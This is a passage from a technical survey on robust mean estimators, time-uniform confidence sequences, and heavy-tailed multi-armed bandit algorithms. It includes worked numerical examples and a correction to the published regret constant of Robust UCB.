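The proof counts how many values differ between two data sets. A data set is safe if the estimator gives an acceptable answer after any change to at most εn of its values. The answer is therefore also acceptable for any data set that differs from a safe one in at most εn values. A random data set is safe with probability at least 0.9, and a standard concentration inequality then bounds the probability that it differs from every safe one in more than εn values. For n = 1,000, this bound is about 3 × 10^(−8) with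 ε = 0.1 and about 0.026 with ε = 0.05.

The theorem greatly strengthens a 90% guarantee but leaves the error bound unchanged, which allows for a share ε of false values. A failure probability of δ requires ε to be about √(log(2/δ)/n), which is much larger than log(1/δ)/n. With n = 10,000 and δ = 10^(−6), this ε is 0.038, and the error is of order σ√ε = 0.20σ. The best possible error on clean data is of order 0.04σ. Cherapanamjeri and Lee therefore claim optimality only when ε is a constant and δ shrinks exponentially with n.

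The estimator also has to be deterministic. A randomized estimator designed to fail on 5% of its runs can still meet the 90% requirement, but no amount of data would raise its success rate above 95%. Median-of-means is deterministic if it assigns observations to blocks in order of arrival, but not if it shuffles them at random.

Lee et al. (2025), in *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R*, show another benefit of robustness when estimating the mean of a single quantity. Every estimator that is both sub-Gaussian and robust to outliers, including the estimator of Lee and Valiant, also satisfies a form of optimality that depends on the particular distribution instead of the worst case. Researchers had previously established this only for median-of-means.

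The converse of Cherapanamjeri and Lee's theorem is false. They construct an estimator for data with many coordinates that has the best possible order of error under heavy tails but deliberately adds an error proportional to a measure of the data's spread. This measure stays small for genuine heavy-tailed data, but an adversary can inflate it. They also prove that a general method of cleaning corrupted data can make every good heavy-tailed estimator robust only if the cleaning itself removes nearly all the outliers or makes them harmless.

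Median-of-means with its standard number of blocks is a simpler counterexample in one dimension. With 1,000 observations and δ = 0.01, it uses 37 blocks, so an adversary who knows the blocks can move the estimate by any amount with one false value in each of 19 blocks, which is less than 2% of the data.

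## Confidence intervals that stay valid while data keep arriving

The intervals in the previous sections assume that the analyst fixes the number of observations before seeing any data. A bandit learner cannot do this, because it plays an arm more often when its rewards have been high and drops it when they have been low. The number of observations from an arm therefore depends on their values. If an arm's first ten rewards are low by chance, the learner may never play it again, and those ten rewards remain the only evidence about that arm.

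The same problem affects anyone who checks an interval repeatedly and stops when the result looks clear. For Gaussian data, a 95% interval misses the true mean 5% of the time at any one sample size. If an analyst computes it after each of ten equal batches, at least one of the ten intervals misses in about 19% of experiments. With 100 batches the figure is about 37%, and it tends to 100% as the number of checks grows.

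Confidence intervals from robust estimators can also exceed their stated error rate when they are recomputed as data arrive. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, computed Catoni's 95% interval after every observation in 250 simulated runs of 800 observations from a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The share of runs in which at least one interval had missed the true mean passed 5% early on.

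A learner needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The intervals stay valid whatever rule the learner uses to decide when to stop sampling. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967.

### Splitting the failure probability over sample sizes

The simplest way to build a confidence sequence is to apply a union bound over sample sizes. The learner computes the interval for t observations at failure probability δ/(t(t+1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The table gives the half-width (the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval) for σ = 1 and δ = 0.05.

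| Estimator | t = 1,000, one check | t = 1,000, union bound | t = 10,000, one check | t = 10,000, union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with Chebyshev's inequality | 0.14 | 141 | 0.045 | 447 |
| Median-of-means | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Catoni's estimator | 0.086 | 0.19 | 0.027 | 0.067 |

For the two robust estimators, the union bound adds about 2 log t to log(1/δ), which makes their intervals two to three times as wide in these examples. Chebyshev's interval widens as data arrive, because the failure probability allowed at step t falls faster than 1/t.

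The union bound is wasteful because it counts closely related failures separately. The averages of 1,000 and of 1,001 observations share all but one value, so if one interval misses the true mean, the other probably does too. Stitching, also called peeling, reduces this waste by dividing time into epochs that grow geometrically, for example by a factor of e, and assigning one failure probability to each epoch. The number of epochs up to time t grows like log t, reaching only seven at t = 1,000, so the added term grows like log log t instead of log t. The method needs an inequality that holds simultaneously for all sample sizes within an epoch.

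Median-of-means is also difficult to update because its number of blocks, 8 log(1/δ), depends on δ. With an overall δ of 0.05, a single check at 1,000 observations requires 24 blocks, but the union bound requires 135 blocks at t = 1,000 and 172 at t = 10,000. Each increase changes the block size, so the learner has to regroup the old observations and recompute the block averages.

### Why one estimate cannot serve every δ

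The regrouping would be unnecessary if one estimator were sub-Gaussian at every confidence level. Devroye and colleagues proved that no such estimator exists if the analyst assumes only a finite variance. Lugosi and Mendelson give a simplified version. For any sample size n and any constant L ≥ 50, no estimator has an error of at most Lσ√(log(2/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ for all finite-variance distributions at both

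δ₁ = 1/(2e√(L³ + 1)) and δ₂ = 2e^(−L⁴/4).

The proof compares two Poisson distributions, which model counts of rare events. Under one, each of the n observations has mean 1/n, so their expected total is 1. Under the other, each has mean c/n, where c = L³ + 1, so the expected total is c. Given that the total equals c, the individual counts have the same distribution in both cases, and therefore so does the estimate.

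A total of c is common under the second distribution, so an estimator that is accurate there at level δ₁ must usually return a value near c/n when the total is c. That value is far too high under the first distribution. A total of c has a probability of only about 1/(e·c!) under the first distribution, but this is still much larger than δ₂, so the estimator makes a large error more often than δ₂ allows.

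For L = 50, this version has δ₁ of about 0.0005 and δ₂ = 2e^(−1,562,500). These values are so extreme that the simplified theorem does not rule out a single estimator that works at all the confidence levels learners use. Lugosi and Mendelson chose these values to keep the argument short and refer readers to the original paper for more general ones.

The two Poisson distributions have variances 1/n and c/n, so the argument fails if the analyst knows the variance to within a constant factor. In that case, Devroye and colleagues show how to build one estimator that works for many values of δ. The analyst computes intervals at δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, starts with the widest, and adds narrower ones as long as all of them share at least one point. The estimate is the midpoint of the shared part.

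With probability at least 1 − 2^(1−k), the interval at level 2^(−k) and all the wider ones contain μ. When they do, the estimate also lies in the interval at level 2^(−k), so its error is at most the length of that interval. Covering all levels at once raises the constant in the error bound by a factor of √(1 + 2 log 2), or about 1.54. An upper bound v on the variance is enough, but the error is then proportional to √v instead of σ.

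### The cost of an update

A learner that updates its estimates every round also has to consider memory and computing time, which differ greatly between estimators.

- **Truncated mean.** With a fixed δ, the learner stores only a running sum and a count. If δ decreases over time, however, the thresholds for past observations also decrease, and the learner would need the old data to apply them. Fixing δ in advance for a known number of rounds avoids this.
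- **Median-of-means.** With a fixed δ, the learner assigns arriving observations to the k blocks in turn and stores k sums, which takes memory of order log(1/δ). Under the union bound above, the required number of blocks rises by one each time t grows by about 6%. If the learner rebuilds all blocks at each rise, the total work up to round t is about 17 passes over the data, but the learner has to store every observation.
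- **Catoni's estimator.** Each observation enters the equation through its distance from the unknown solution, so the learner has to store all the data and go through them several times per update. Wang and Ramdas cite this cost as the reason they simulated Catoni's interval in only 250 runs, compared with 2,000 for each of their sequences.

### Ville's inequality

Most modern confidence sequences use a non-negative supermartingale, a sequence of non-negative random quantities whose expected next value, given everything so far, is at most the current value. An example is the capital of a gambler who plays fair or unfavourable games and cannot borrow. If the capital starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). It holds because a gambler who stops on reaching 1/δ still has an expected capital of at most 1, which would be impossible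 if the probability of reaching 1/δ were greater than δ.

To build a confidence sequence, the learner runs one such game for each candidate value m of the mean, with rules that make the game fair or unfavourable if m is the true mean. The learner discards m when its capital in that game reaches 1/δ. The probability of ever discarding the true mean is then at most δ, and the remaining candidates form the confidence set. With K arms, the learner runs a separate sequence for each arm at level δ/K and needs no union bound over time.

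### The Catoni-style sequence

Wang and Ramdas build the capital from Catoni's influence function ψ. The learner chooses a weight λ_i for the i-th observation before seeing it. If the variance is at most σ², the factor

exp(ψ(λ_i(X_i − μ)) − λ_i²σ²/2)

has an expectation of at most 1, by the same inequality as in Catoni's proof. The product of these factors is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, and so is the product with −ψ in place of ψ. Applying Ville's inequality to each at level δ/2 gives a confidence set that contains every m with

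|Σ ψ(λ_i(X_i − m))| ≤ (σ²/2) Σ λ_i² + log(2/δ).

The sum on the left decreases as m increases, so a standard root-finding method gives both ends of the interval. When the weights are small, the half-width is roughly the right-hand side divided by Σ λ_i. With a constant weight λ, the half-width cannot fall below λσ²/2, so the weights have to shrink as data arrive. Wang and Ramdas shrink λ_t roughly like 1/√t, using Catoni's formula for the scale at sample size t.

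With these weights, and with σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the half-width is about 0.12 after 1,000 observations and 0.052 after 10,000. With Catoni's estimator and the union bound, it is 0.19 and 0.067. In one of Wang and Ramdas's examples, the lower end of the interval rose above 0 after 246 observations with the new sequence and after 880 with the union bound.

The width of this sequence shrinks like 1/√t up to logarithmic factors. A stitched version achieves the best possible order, √(log log t/t). By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average deviates from μ by nearly σ√(2 log log t/t) infinitely often, so narrower intervals around the average would eventually miss μ. The factor √(log log t) is only about 30% larger at a trillion observations than at 1,000. The stitched version has larger constants, and Wang and Ramdas found no benefit from it up to 10,000 observations.

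Their simulations compare the sequence with several alternatives:

- On the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the share of runs with any miss stayed below 5% over 800 observations.
- On a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and on Gaussian data, the sequence was only slightly wider than Catoni's interval for a fixed sample size.
- On Gaussian data with 250 observations, its width was almost the same as that of a sequence that requires sub-Gaussian data, for a range of small δ.
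- An older inequality by Dubins and Savage gives a sequence centred on a weighted average. Its width grows like 1/√δ, and its half-width at δ = 0.05 and t = 1,000 is already about 0.86σ.

In all of these simulations the method used the exact variance. As with Catoni's estimator, a loose variance bound widens the interval.

### Learning the variance from the data

*Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, November 2026) removes most of this inefficiency for data with slightly lighter tails. The method requires a known bound on a central moment of some order p above 2. In the exponent, each factor subtracts the observed λ²(X − μ)²/2 instead of the assumed λ²σ²/2. It also subtracts a correction of order |λ|^q, where q is the smaller of p and 3. Since q exceeds 2, the correction becomes negligible as the weights λ shrink. For independent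 observations from one distribution, the half-width approaches σ√(2 log log t/t) with the true σ, even if the moment bound is loose. The method uses constant memory and a fixed number of operations per observation.

For sub-Gaussian data, Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada compared a similar sequence with a standard one, the normal-mixture sequence, on 2,000 simulated Gaussian paths. The table shows the ratio of the average widths at 95% confidence.

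| Known bound on the spread | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the true σ | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Equal to the true σ | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The new sequence is thus wider in small samples, and its advantage is largest when the known bound is loose.

A moment bound of order 2 or less does not allow this. *Optimal e-value testing for properly constrained hypotheses* (2024) derives a confidence sequence from a bound on the raw second moment, E[X²], instead of the variance, and extends it to moments of order 1 + r. As with the truncated mean, a bound on a raw moment becomes loose when the mean is far from zero.

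When the variance is infinite, Wang and Ramdas replace x²/2 in the influence function with |x|^(1+r)/(1+r) and σ² with the moment bound v. The weights shrink like t^(−1/(1+r)), and the width is of order log t × t^(−r/(1+r)), which matches the best rate for a fixed sample size except for the factor log t. *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (Bhatt, Fang and colleagues, 2022) obtains the same rate with a smaller coefficient on the moment term, 0.44 instead of 0.67 at r = 0.5. Both versions require known values of r and v.

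A lower confidence limit requires weaker assumptions when the data are non-negative, since extreme values then seldom make an estimate too low. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (Mineiro, 2022) constructs a lower limit that adapts to an unknown moment bound, even when the variance is infinite. The mean may change over time, in which case the method bounds the running average of the means. It gives an upper limit only in special cases, such as bounded rewards.

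### Contaminated streams

Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, adapt the Catoni-style sequence to contaminated data. They use the narrowest of Catoni's influence functions ψ, which stays between −log 2 and log 2. Since exp(ψ) then lies between 1/2 and 2, replacing a share ε of the distribution changes the expectation of exp(ψ) by at most 1.5ε. Dividing each factor by 1 + λ²σ²/2 + 1.5ε, instead of multiplying it by exp(−λ²σ²/2), makes the product a supermartingale again, and the guarantee holds even against an adversary.

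The allowance of 1.5ε applies to every observation, so if the weights shrank, the allowances would add up faster than the weights and the interval would grow without limit. Wang and Ramdas therefore use a constant weight, √ε/(2σ). For ε = 0.05 and 1,000 observations that are mostly clean, the interval is about 1.5σ wide. Their theorem guarantees only that the width is at most 28σ√ε, or 6.3σ, with high probability. No valid interval can always be narrower than σ√ε, or 0.22σ. An interval from Lugosi and Mendelson's bound for the trimmed mean would be more than 30σ wide.

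The infinite-variance version has a width of order v^(1/(1+r)) × ε^(r/(1+r)), again the best possible order. All versions require both ε and the moment bound. Wang and Ramdas left open whether a valid interval is possible without ε. Luo and Gao later addressed this for Gaussian data and a fixed sample size.

### Medians and other quantiles

A confidence sequence for the median needs no moment bound. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, start from the same fact as the interval from ranks for a fixed sample size: the number of observations below the median behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. Ville's inequality with stitching bounds its deviation from t/2 at all times. With probability at least 1 − δ, the median always lies between the sample quantiles at levels 1/2 − u_t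 and 1/2 + u_t, where

u_t = 0.72√((1.4 log log(2.04t) + log(9.97/δ))/t).

For δ = 0.05 and t = 1,000, u_t is 0.065, so the time-uniform interval runs from about the 435th to the 565th smallest value. An interval for a single check runs from the 469th to the 532nd, about half as many ranks. If the share of false records is at most ε at every sample size, adding ε to u_t keeps the sequence valid.

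Howard and Ramdas also give a version whose width is of order √(log t/t). This rate is slightly worse, but the intervals are narrower at practical sample sizes. The learner can tune the sequence for a particular sample size m. The intervals become loose quickly as the sample size drops below about m/2 but only slowly as it grows past m, so Howard and Ramdas recommend setting m near the smallest sample size at which the learner will need an interval.

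A third version covers all quantiles at once, so an analyst can choose which quantile to study after seeing the data. At t = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, its intervals extend 8.6 percentage points to each side of each quantile, compared with 6.5 for the median alone.

Howard and Ramdas use their sequences to find the arm with the highest median or other quantile. Their algorithm repeatedly samples the arm with the highest lower limit and the arm with the highest upper limit among the rest. It stops when one arm's lower limit is at least as high as every other arm's upper limit. In simulations it needed a fifth to a fiftieth as many samples as earlier methods.

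The last table lists what a learner must know, besides δ, to compute each sequence.

| Sequence | Estimates | Required knowledge | Width as t grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni-style, stitched (Wang and Ramdas) | mean | variance bound | σ√(log log t/t), with the assumed σ |
| Infinite variance (Bhatt and colleagues) | mean | r and v | log t × t^(−r/(1+r)) |
| Observed squares (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada) | mean | bound on a moment of order above 2 | σ√(log log t/t), with the true σ |
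| Contamination-robust (Wang and Ramdas) | mean | variance bound and ε | levels off at order σ√ε |
| Ranks (Howard and Ramdas) | median, other quantiles | nothing | √(log log t/t) in quantile levels |

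## Upper confidence bounds for heavy-tailed rewards

The UCB rule for bounded rewards adds Hoeffding's width to each arm's average reward. For heavy-tailed rewards, Bubeck and colleagues replace the average with a robust mean estimate and Hoeffding's width with that estimator's own width, leaving the rest of the rule unchanged. With a suitable estimator, the regret of their Robust UCB rule grows only logarithmically with T even when the variance is infinite, although heavier tails increase the regret from arms whose means are close to the best arm's.

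### The rule

Suppose the learner has seen s rewards from an arm with mean μ. Robust UCB needs an estimate that exceeds μ by more than

W = v^(1/(1+r)) × (c log(1/δ)/s)^(r/(1+r))

with probability at most δ, and falls short of μ by more than W with probability at most δ. The constant c depends on the estimator. For finite variance (r = 1) it is 32 for median-of-means and 4 for Catoni's estimator. It is 2 for the ordinary average if the analyst knows that the rewards are sub-Gaussian.

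In round t, the learner plays the arm with the largest index, where an arm's index is its estimate plus W at δ = t^(−3).

Bubeck and colleagues state the requirement for every δ and every number of rewards s, but if the analyst assumes only a bound on the variance, no estimator can meet it when s is much smaller than log(1/δ). Median-of-means needs at least 8 log(1/δ) rewards, and Catoni's bound needs 4 log(1/δ). The learner therefore treats an arm's index as infinite until the arm has that many plays, as Bubeck and colleagues do for Catoni's estimator. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner must play every arm about 222 times with median-of-means and 111 times with Catoni's estimator.

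### Why a worse arm gets few plays

Take an arm with mean μ and gap Δ, and let

u = 3c v^(1/r) (2/Δ)^((1+r)/r) log T.

Solving W = Δ/2 for s shows that after u plays, the worse arm's width W is at most Δ/2 in every round up to T. If the worse arm's estimate is then at most μ + W and the best arm's index is above its true mean μ*, the worse arm's index is at most μ + 2W ≤ μ + Δ = μ*, so the learner plays a different arm. After u plays, the learner can therefore play the worse arm again only if one of the two confidence bounds fails.

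The number of times each arm is played depends on the rewards, so the proof must cover every possible count. In round t, each arm has fewer than t earlier plays. For each possible count, the bound fails with probability at most t^(−3), so the probability that it fails at any count is below t^(−2) for one arm and 2t^(−2) for both. Summed over all rounds, this is at most π²/3, or about 3.3. The expected number of plays of the worse arm is therefore at most u + 5, including rounding, provided that u is at least the number of forced plays. For finite variance, u is smaller than the number of forced plays only if Δ exceeds 4√v for median-of-means or 2√v for Catoni's estimator.

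Multiplying by Δ gives the regret from this arm, which for r = 1 is at most about 12cv log T/Δ, the same form as for bounded rewards. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* includes heavy-tailed rewards among its examples, but it uses a width that shrinks like 1/√s, so it covers only the finite-variance case.

A learner who knows T in advance can use the fixed value δ = T^(−2). The probability that any of the relevant bounds fails during the run is then at most 2/T. A failure adds at most T plays, so failures add at most 2 to the expected count. The factor 3c in u becomes 2c.

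### The published constant

Bubeck and colleagues' 2012 preprint uses δ = t^(−2) and gives a smaller bound on the expected number of plays:

2c v^(1/r) (1/Δ)^((1+r)/r) log T + 5.

Two steps of the preprint's proof do not support this. The proof uses the number of plays at which W falls to Δ, but the argument needs W to fall to Δ/2. The correct number is larger by a factor of 2^((1+r)/r), which is 4 at r = 1 and 8 at r = 0.5. The proof also bounds the failure probability in round t by 2/t³, but t possible counts with probability t^(−2) each give 2/t. Over T rounds, these probabilities add up to about 2 log T instead of a constant.

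The stated requirement alone is not enough to recover the missing factor. An estimator can meet it while overestimating the worse arm by W and underestimating the best arm by W, and the learner then plays the worse arm until W falls to Δ/2.

The journal version appeared in 2013. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) quotes its regret bound with the same constant 2c, and Cholaquidis, Joly and Moreno (2024), in *GROS*, quote both the choice δ = t^(−2) and that constant. The correction therefore applies to the theorem as later papers use it. With δ = t^(−2), the corrected bound is

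2c v^(1/r) (2/Δ)^((1+r)/r) log T

plus at most about 2 log T, so the regret is still logarithmic. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the same limitation for bounded rewards: with δ = t^(−α), the plain union bound gives a constant number of failures only for α > 2. The finer peeling argument works for any α > 1.

### A worked example

Let v = 1, r = 1, Δ = 0.5 and T = 10,000. The table gives the bound on the number of plays of the worse arm, without the small additive constants. The last column shows how often the learner would play the worse arm with δ = t^(−3) if every estimate equalled the true mean.

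| Estimator | c | Bound, δ = t^(−3) | Bound, δ = T^(−2) | Published formula | Plays with exact estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median-of-means | 32 | 14,150 | 9,430 | 2,360 | 1,320 |
| Catoni's estimator | 4 | 1,770 | 1,180 | 295 | 300 |
| Average, rewards known to be sub-Gaussian | 2 | 880 | 590 | 147 | 170 |

The first bound for median-of-means exceeds the number of rounds, so it is uninformative. Even with T known, the bound of 9,430 is close to the trivial limit of 10,000. The proof of the published formula does not establish that median-of-means gives an informative bound here, although the formula makes it appear to.

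The bounds are far above the values in the last column because the proof allows the worse arm's estimate to be too high by the full width W. With exact estimates, the learner stops favouring the worse arm when that arm's width equals the gap plus the best arm's width. A median-of-means learner may therefore do much better than its guarantee, but it plays the worse arm more than four times as often as a learner using Catoni's estimator, because its confidence widths are larger.

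The bound on plays grows without limit as Δ shrinks, but an arm with a small gap costs little per play, and T plays cost at most ΔT. For Catoni's estimator in this example, the two limits meet at Δ = 0.21, where the regret is at most about 2,100. For K arms with any gaps, the same reasoning bounds the regret by a constant times

v^(1/(1+r)) (K log T)^(r/(1+r)) T^(1/(1+r)).

At r = 1 this is √(vKT log T). At r = 0.5 it grows with the number of rounds as T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2), ignoring the logarithmic factor.

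### The estimate does not need v, but the index does

Median-of-means can compute its estimate without a moment bound, which Bubeck and colleagues list as an advantage. But the Robust UCB index also includes the width W, which contains both v and r. A learner who uses median-of-means in Robust UCB therefore needs the same knowledge as one who uses Catoni's estimator, although with median-of-means an error in v changes only the width, not the estimate.

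Setting v larger than necessary raises the bound on plays, which grows like v^(1/r). Doubling v doubles the bound at r = 1 and quadruples it at r = 0.5. If v is too small, the confidence bounds may fail more often than the proof allows, and the regret guarantee no longer holds.

The variance v can be large. It is 999 for the rare-payout option, which pays 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. If the other option always pays 0.5, the bound for Catoni's estimator over a million rounds is about 2.6 million plays of the worse option, which is again uninformative because it exceeds the number of rounds. If its estimates were exact, the learner would play the sure option about 180,000 times and lose about 90,000. The learner who commits after 100 trials of each option loses about 500,000 in nine runs out of ten.

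*Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Piecewise-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* still assumes a common moment bound but lets the arms' means jump at unknown times. Its Robust-CPD-UCB rule adds a test for these jumps, based on Catoni's estimator.

### What no learner can beat

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the factor Δ^(−1/r) in the regret is unavoidable, using two arms that differ only in their probability of a nonzero reward. With γ = (2Δ)^(1/r), the better arm gives a reward of 1/γ with probability p = γ^(1+r) and 0 otherwise. The worse arm gives the same reward with probability p/2 and 0 otherwise. The means are 2Δ and Δ, and the raw moment of order 1 + r is at most 1 for both arms.

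A learner that always plays the first arm has no regret if that arm is the better one. The theorem excludes such learners by requiring that, on every problem in the class, the number of plays of a worse arm grows more slowly than any power of T. A learner that meets this requirement has to keep testing the worse arm until its rewards make it implausible that it gives a reward as often as the better one. Most plays of either arm return 0 and carry almost no information. The average information per play is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two distributions and is about 0.15p for small p. The learner needs a total of about log T, so it has to play the worse arm at least about 6.5 log T/p times for large T.

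The table applies this to Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds.

| | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 5 | 25 |
| Probability of a payout, better arm | 4% | 0.8% |
| Probability of a payout, worse arm | 2% | 0.4% |
| Plays of the worse arm, at least about | 2,200 | 11,200 |
| Regret, at least about | 220 | 1,120 |

Halving the gap doubles the regret at r = 1 and quadruples it at r = 0.5. Bubeck and colleagues state the lower bound as 0.4 Δ^(−1/r) log T for every r, but the constant this pair of arms gives shrinks like 2^(−1/r) and falls below 0.4 when r is under about 1/3.

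Their second lower bound covers the worst choice of gaps for a given T. It uses one better arm and K − 1 worse ones, with Δ = (K/T)^(r/(1+r)). With K = 10, T = 1,000,000 and r = 0.5, the payout is about 540, and an arm's equal share of 100,000 plays contains on average 8 payouts if it is the better arm and 4 if it is not. An arm with 4 expected payouts produces 8 or more about 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the nine worse arms does so is about 38%. The learner cannot reliably find the better arm, and its regret is at least

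0.01 K^(r/(1+r)) T^(1/(1+r)).

Without the constant, this expression is about 21,500 in the example and about 3,200 for r = 1.

### Removing the extra logarithm

Robust UCB's worst-case bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order (log T)^(r/(1+r)). *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards* (2020) proves that Robust UCB incurs this factor on some problems. The proof uses arms with constant rewards. The width in the index depends on v and not on the observed rewards, so the learner keeps testing the worse arms as if their rewards were noisy.

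A randomised rule can avoid the factor. *Boltzmann Exploration for Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, by Park, Cho and Lee, adapts a rule that chooses each arm with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated reward. The adapted rule's worst-case regret has the best possible order. For fixed gaps, its regret bound replaces log T with log(TΔ^((1+r)/r)/K). With two arms, T = 10,000 and r = 1, this lowers the logarithm from 9.2 to 7.1 at a gap of 0.5, and to 2.5 at a gap of 0.05.

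The rule also gives the probability of each choice by a formula, which helps an analyst who later wants to use the recorded data to estimate how a different rule would have performed. The usual method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each reward by the probability with which the learner chose that arm, so a reward of 5 from an arm chosen with probability 0.1 counts as 50. An error in the probability biases the estimate. Robust UCB never chooses an arm at random, so it provides no usable probabilities for this method. Park and colleagues report that their rule's regret is competitive with the best existing methods in experiments and that the exact probabilities make offline evaluation more stable.

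### Indices that match the lower bound exactly

Robust UCB uses the same width formula for every arm, regardless of the observed rewards. Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen (2021), in *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, instead compute each arm's bound from the empirical distribution of its rewards. Their method requires knowing r and a bound B on the raw moment E|X|^(1+r).

In 1996, Burnetas and Katehakis proved a lower bound on how often a learner must play a worse arm. For an arm with reward distribution η, let KL_inf be the smallest KL divergence from η to any permitted distribution with mean at least μ*, the mean of the best arm. A learner that does well on every problem has to play the worse arm at least about (log T)/KL_inf times in T rounds. Without a moment bound, KL_inf is 0 and the lower bound is infinite, because a tiny probability of an enormous reward can raise the mean to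 any value without visibly changing the data.

Suppose that the best arm always pays 0.5, so μ* = 0.5, that the worse arm always pays 0, and that every arm's second moment is at most 1. For the worse arm, the alternative distribution hardest to rule out pays 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, which gives it mean 0.5 and second moment 1. It produces n zeros in a row with probability 0.75^n. This probability falls to 1/T after log T/log(4/3) plays, which is about 32 at T = 10,000. Robust UCB with Catoni's estimator and v = 1 would play the worse arm about 300 times over the same horizon.

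Agrawal and colleagues turn the lower bound into an index. An arm's index is the largest mean among all permitted distributions whose KL divergence from the observed data, multiplied by the number of plays N, stays below a threshold:

log t + 2 log log t + 2 log(1 + N) + 1.

The number of plays of a worse arm is then at most log T/KL_inf plus terms that grow more slowly, so the leading term matches the lower bound exactly. The slower terms can still matter after many rounds. For the arm whose reward is always 0, the threshold at round 10,000 corresponds to about 80 plays instead of 32.

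The proof uses Ville's inequality to bound the chance that the best arm's index ever falls below that arm's mean. The bound covers all play counts at once, so the leading term of the threshold is log t. Robust UCB takes a union bound over play counts, so its leading term is 2 log t or 3 log t.

Agrawal and colleagues also compare their index with the truncated mean. For equal thresholds, their index is at most a truncated mean plus

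e × B^(1/(1+r)) (log(1/δ)/s)^(r/(1+r)),

where e ≈ 2.72 replaces the 4 in Bubeck and colleagues' bound. Like the truncated mean, the index depends on a bound on the raw moment. The analysis does not extend easily to the central moment because the set of permitted distributions is then no longer convex.

Computing the index takes time proportional to the number of rewards observed from the arm, so updating it every round takes on the order of T² operations. Agrawal and colleagues instead play in batches: when the learner chooses an arm with N earlier plays, it plays that arm another ηN times before recomputing. This reduces the total to order T log log T operations and multiplies the leading term of the regret by at most 1 + η.

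### Simulations

Agrawal and colleagues compared their index to Robust UCB with the truncated mean on two problems with two arms each. They used batches with η = 0.1. The rewards followed generalised Pareto distributions, which have a heavy tail on one side.

| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed r and moment bound B | 0.7 and 7 | 0.1 and 13 |
| Means of the two arms | 1.5 and 0.25 | 9.57 and 5.90 |
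| Regret of Robust UCB relative to the new index | 40 times | 19 times |

On the first problem, KL_inf is about 0.1, so the lower bound on plays of the worse arm is about 10 log T. The corrected guarantee for Robust UCB with the truncated mean and δ = t^(−2) is an upper bound of about 2,900 log T plays, which drops below T only after about 30,000 rounds.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the better estimator, because the simulated index used the threshold log t, which is smaller than the theorem's, while Robust UCB used a wide index with provable guarantees. The new index had clearly higher regret on the first problem when it used the theorem's threshold. With log t, its regret was below the asymptotic lower bound even over long runs, which is possible because that bound holds only as T goes to infinity. Robust UCB performed about the same whether it used one truncation threshold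 for all rewards or a separate one for each.

Cholaquidis and colleagues tested a different estimator, which splits the rewards into blocks and picks the point that needs the smallest radius to include more than half of the block averages. Their two arms had means of 7 and 8, with noise from Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Over 500 runs of 750 rounds each, the robust rule chose arms at random for the first 40 rounds, overtook ordinary UCB after about 120, and kept extending its lead.

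This result is weaker evidence than it looks because neither rule followed its theory. The ordinary rule used the width √(log t/s), which is too narrow for noise with variance 3, so it explored less than its theory requires. For the robust rule, the formula for the number of blocks gives 60 at round 40, more than the number of rewards observed by then. The robust rule's width is also narrower than the paper's error bound by a factor of √8. The simulation shows that a robust rule can win within a few hundred rounds, but it does not test the guarantee.

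### Best-arm identification with a known moment bound

Robust confidence intervals can also be used to identify the better of two arms at a fixed confidence level. The learner samples both arms equally and stops as soon as their intervals no longer overlap. With Catoni's estimator and a union bound over sample sizes, this takes about 1,190 samples from each arm when v = 1, Δ = 0.5 and the overall δ is 0.05, if the estimates are accurate. The Catoni-style confidence sequence is narrower, so the learner can stop sooner.

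For general r, the number of samples per arm is of order v^(1/r) Δ^(−(1+r)/r) log(1/δ), apart from the extra samples needed to allow for repeated checks. The number of plays in Robust UCB depends on the gap in the same way, but with log T in place of log(1/δ).

The 2019 method of Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn replaces the widths with KL_inf, as the regret index does. The learner stops when, for every challenger, the data rule out all permitted pairs of distributions in which the challenger's mean is at least the leader's.

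Minimising regret and identifying the best arm require different sampling. A learner who minimises regret plays the best arm so often that its mean is almost exactly known, and only plays of the worse arm add regret. Best-arm identification requires substantial sampling of both arms. For two Gaussian arms with variance 1 and gap 0.5, the theoretical minimum for identification at δ = 1/10,000 is about 295 samples in total, half from each arm. A learner who minimises regret over 10,000 rounds needs only about 74 plays of the worse arm.

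### Rare runs with very large regret

An algorithm with small average regret can still do very badly in some runs. If the best arm's first rewards are unusually low, its index falls below that of the second-best arm. The learner then plays the second-best arm until the slowly growing log t raises the best arm's index again. In 2024, Fan and Glynn derived a lower bound on the probability of such runs for every algorithm that matches the minimum expected regret exactly. For some families of distributions, the probability that the second-best arm is played more than x times falls only about as fast as 1/x.

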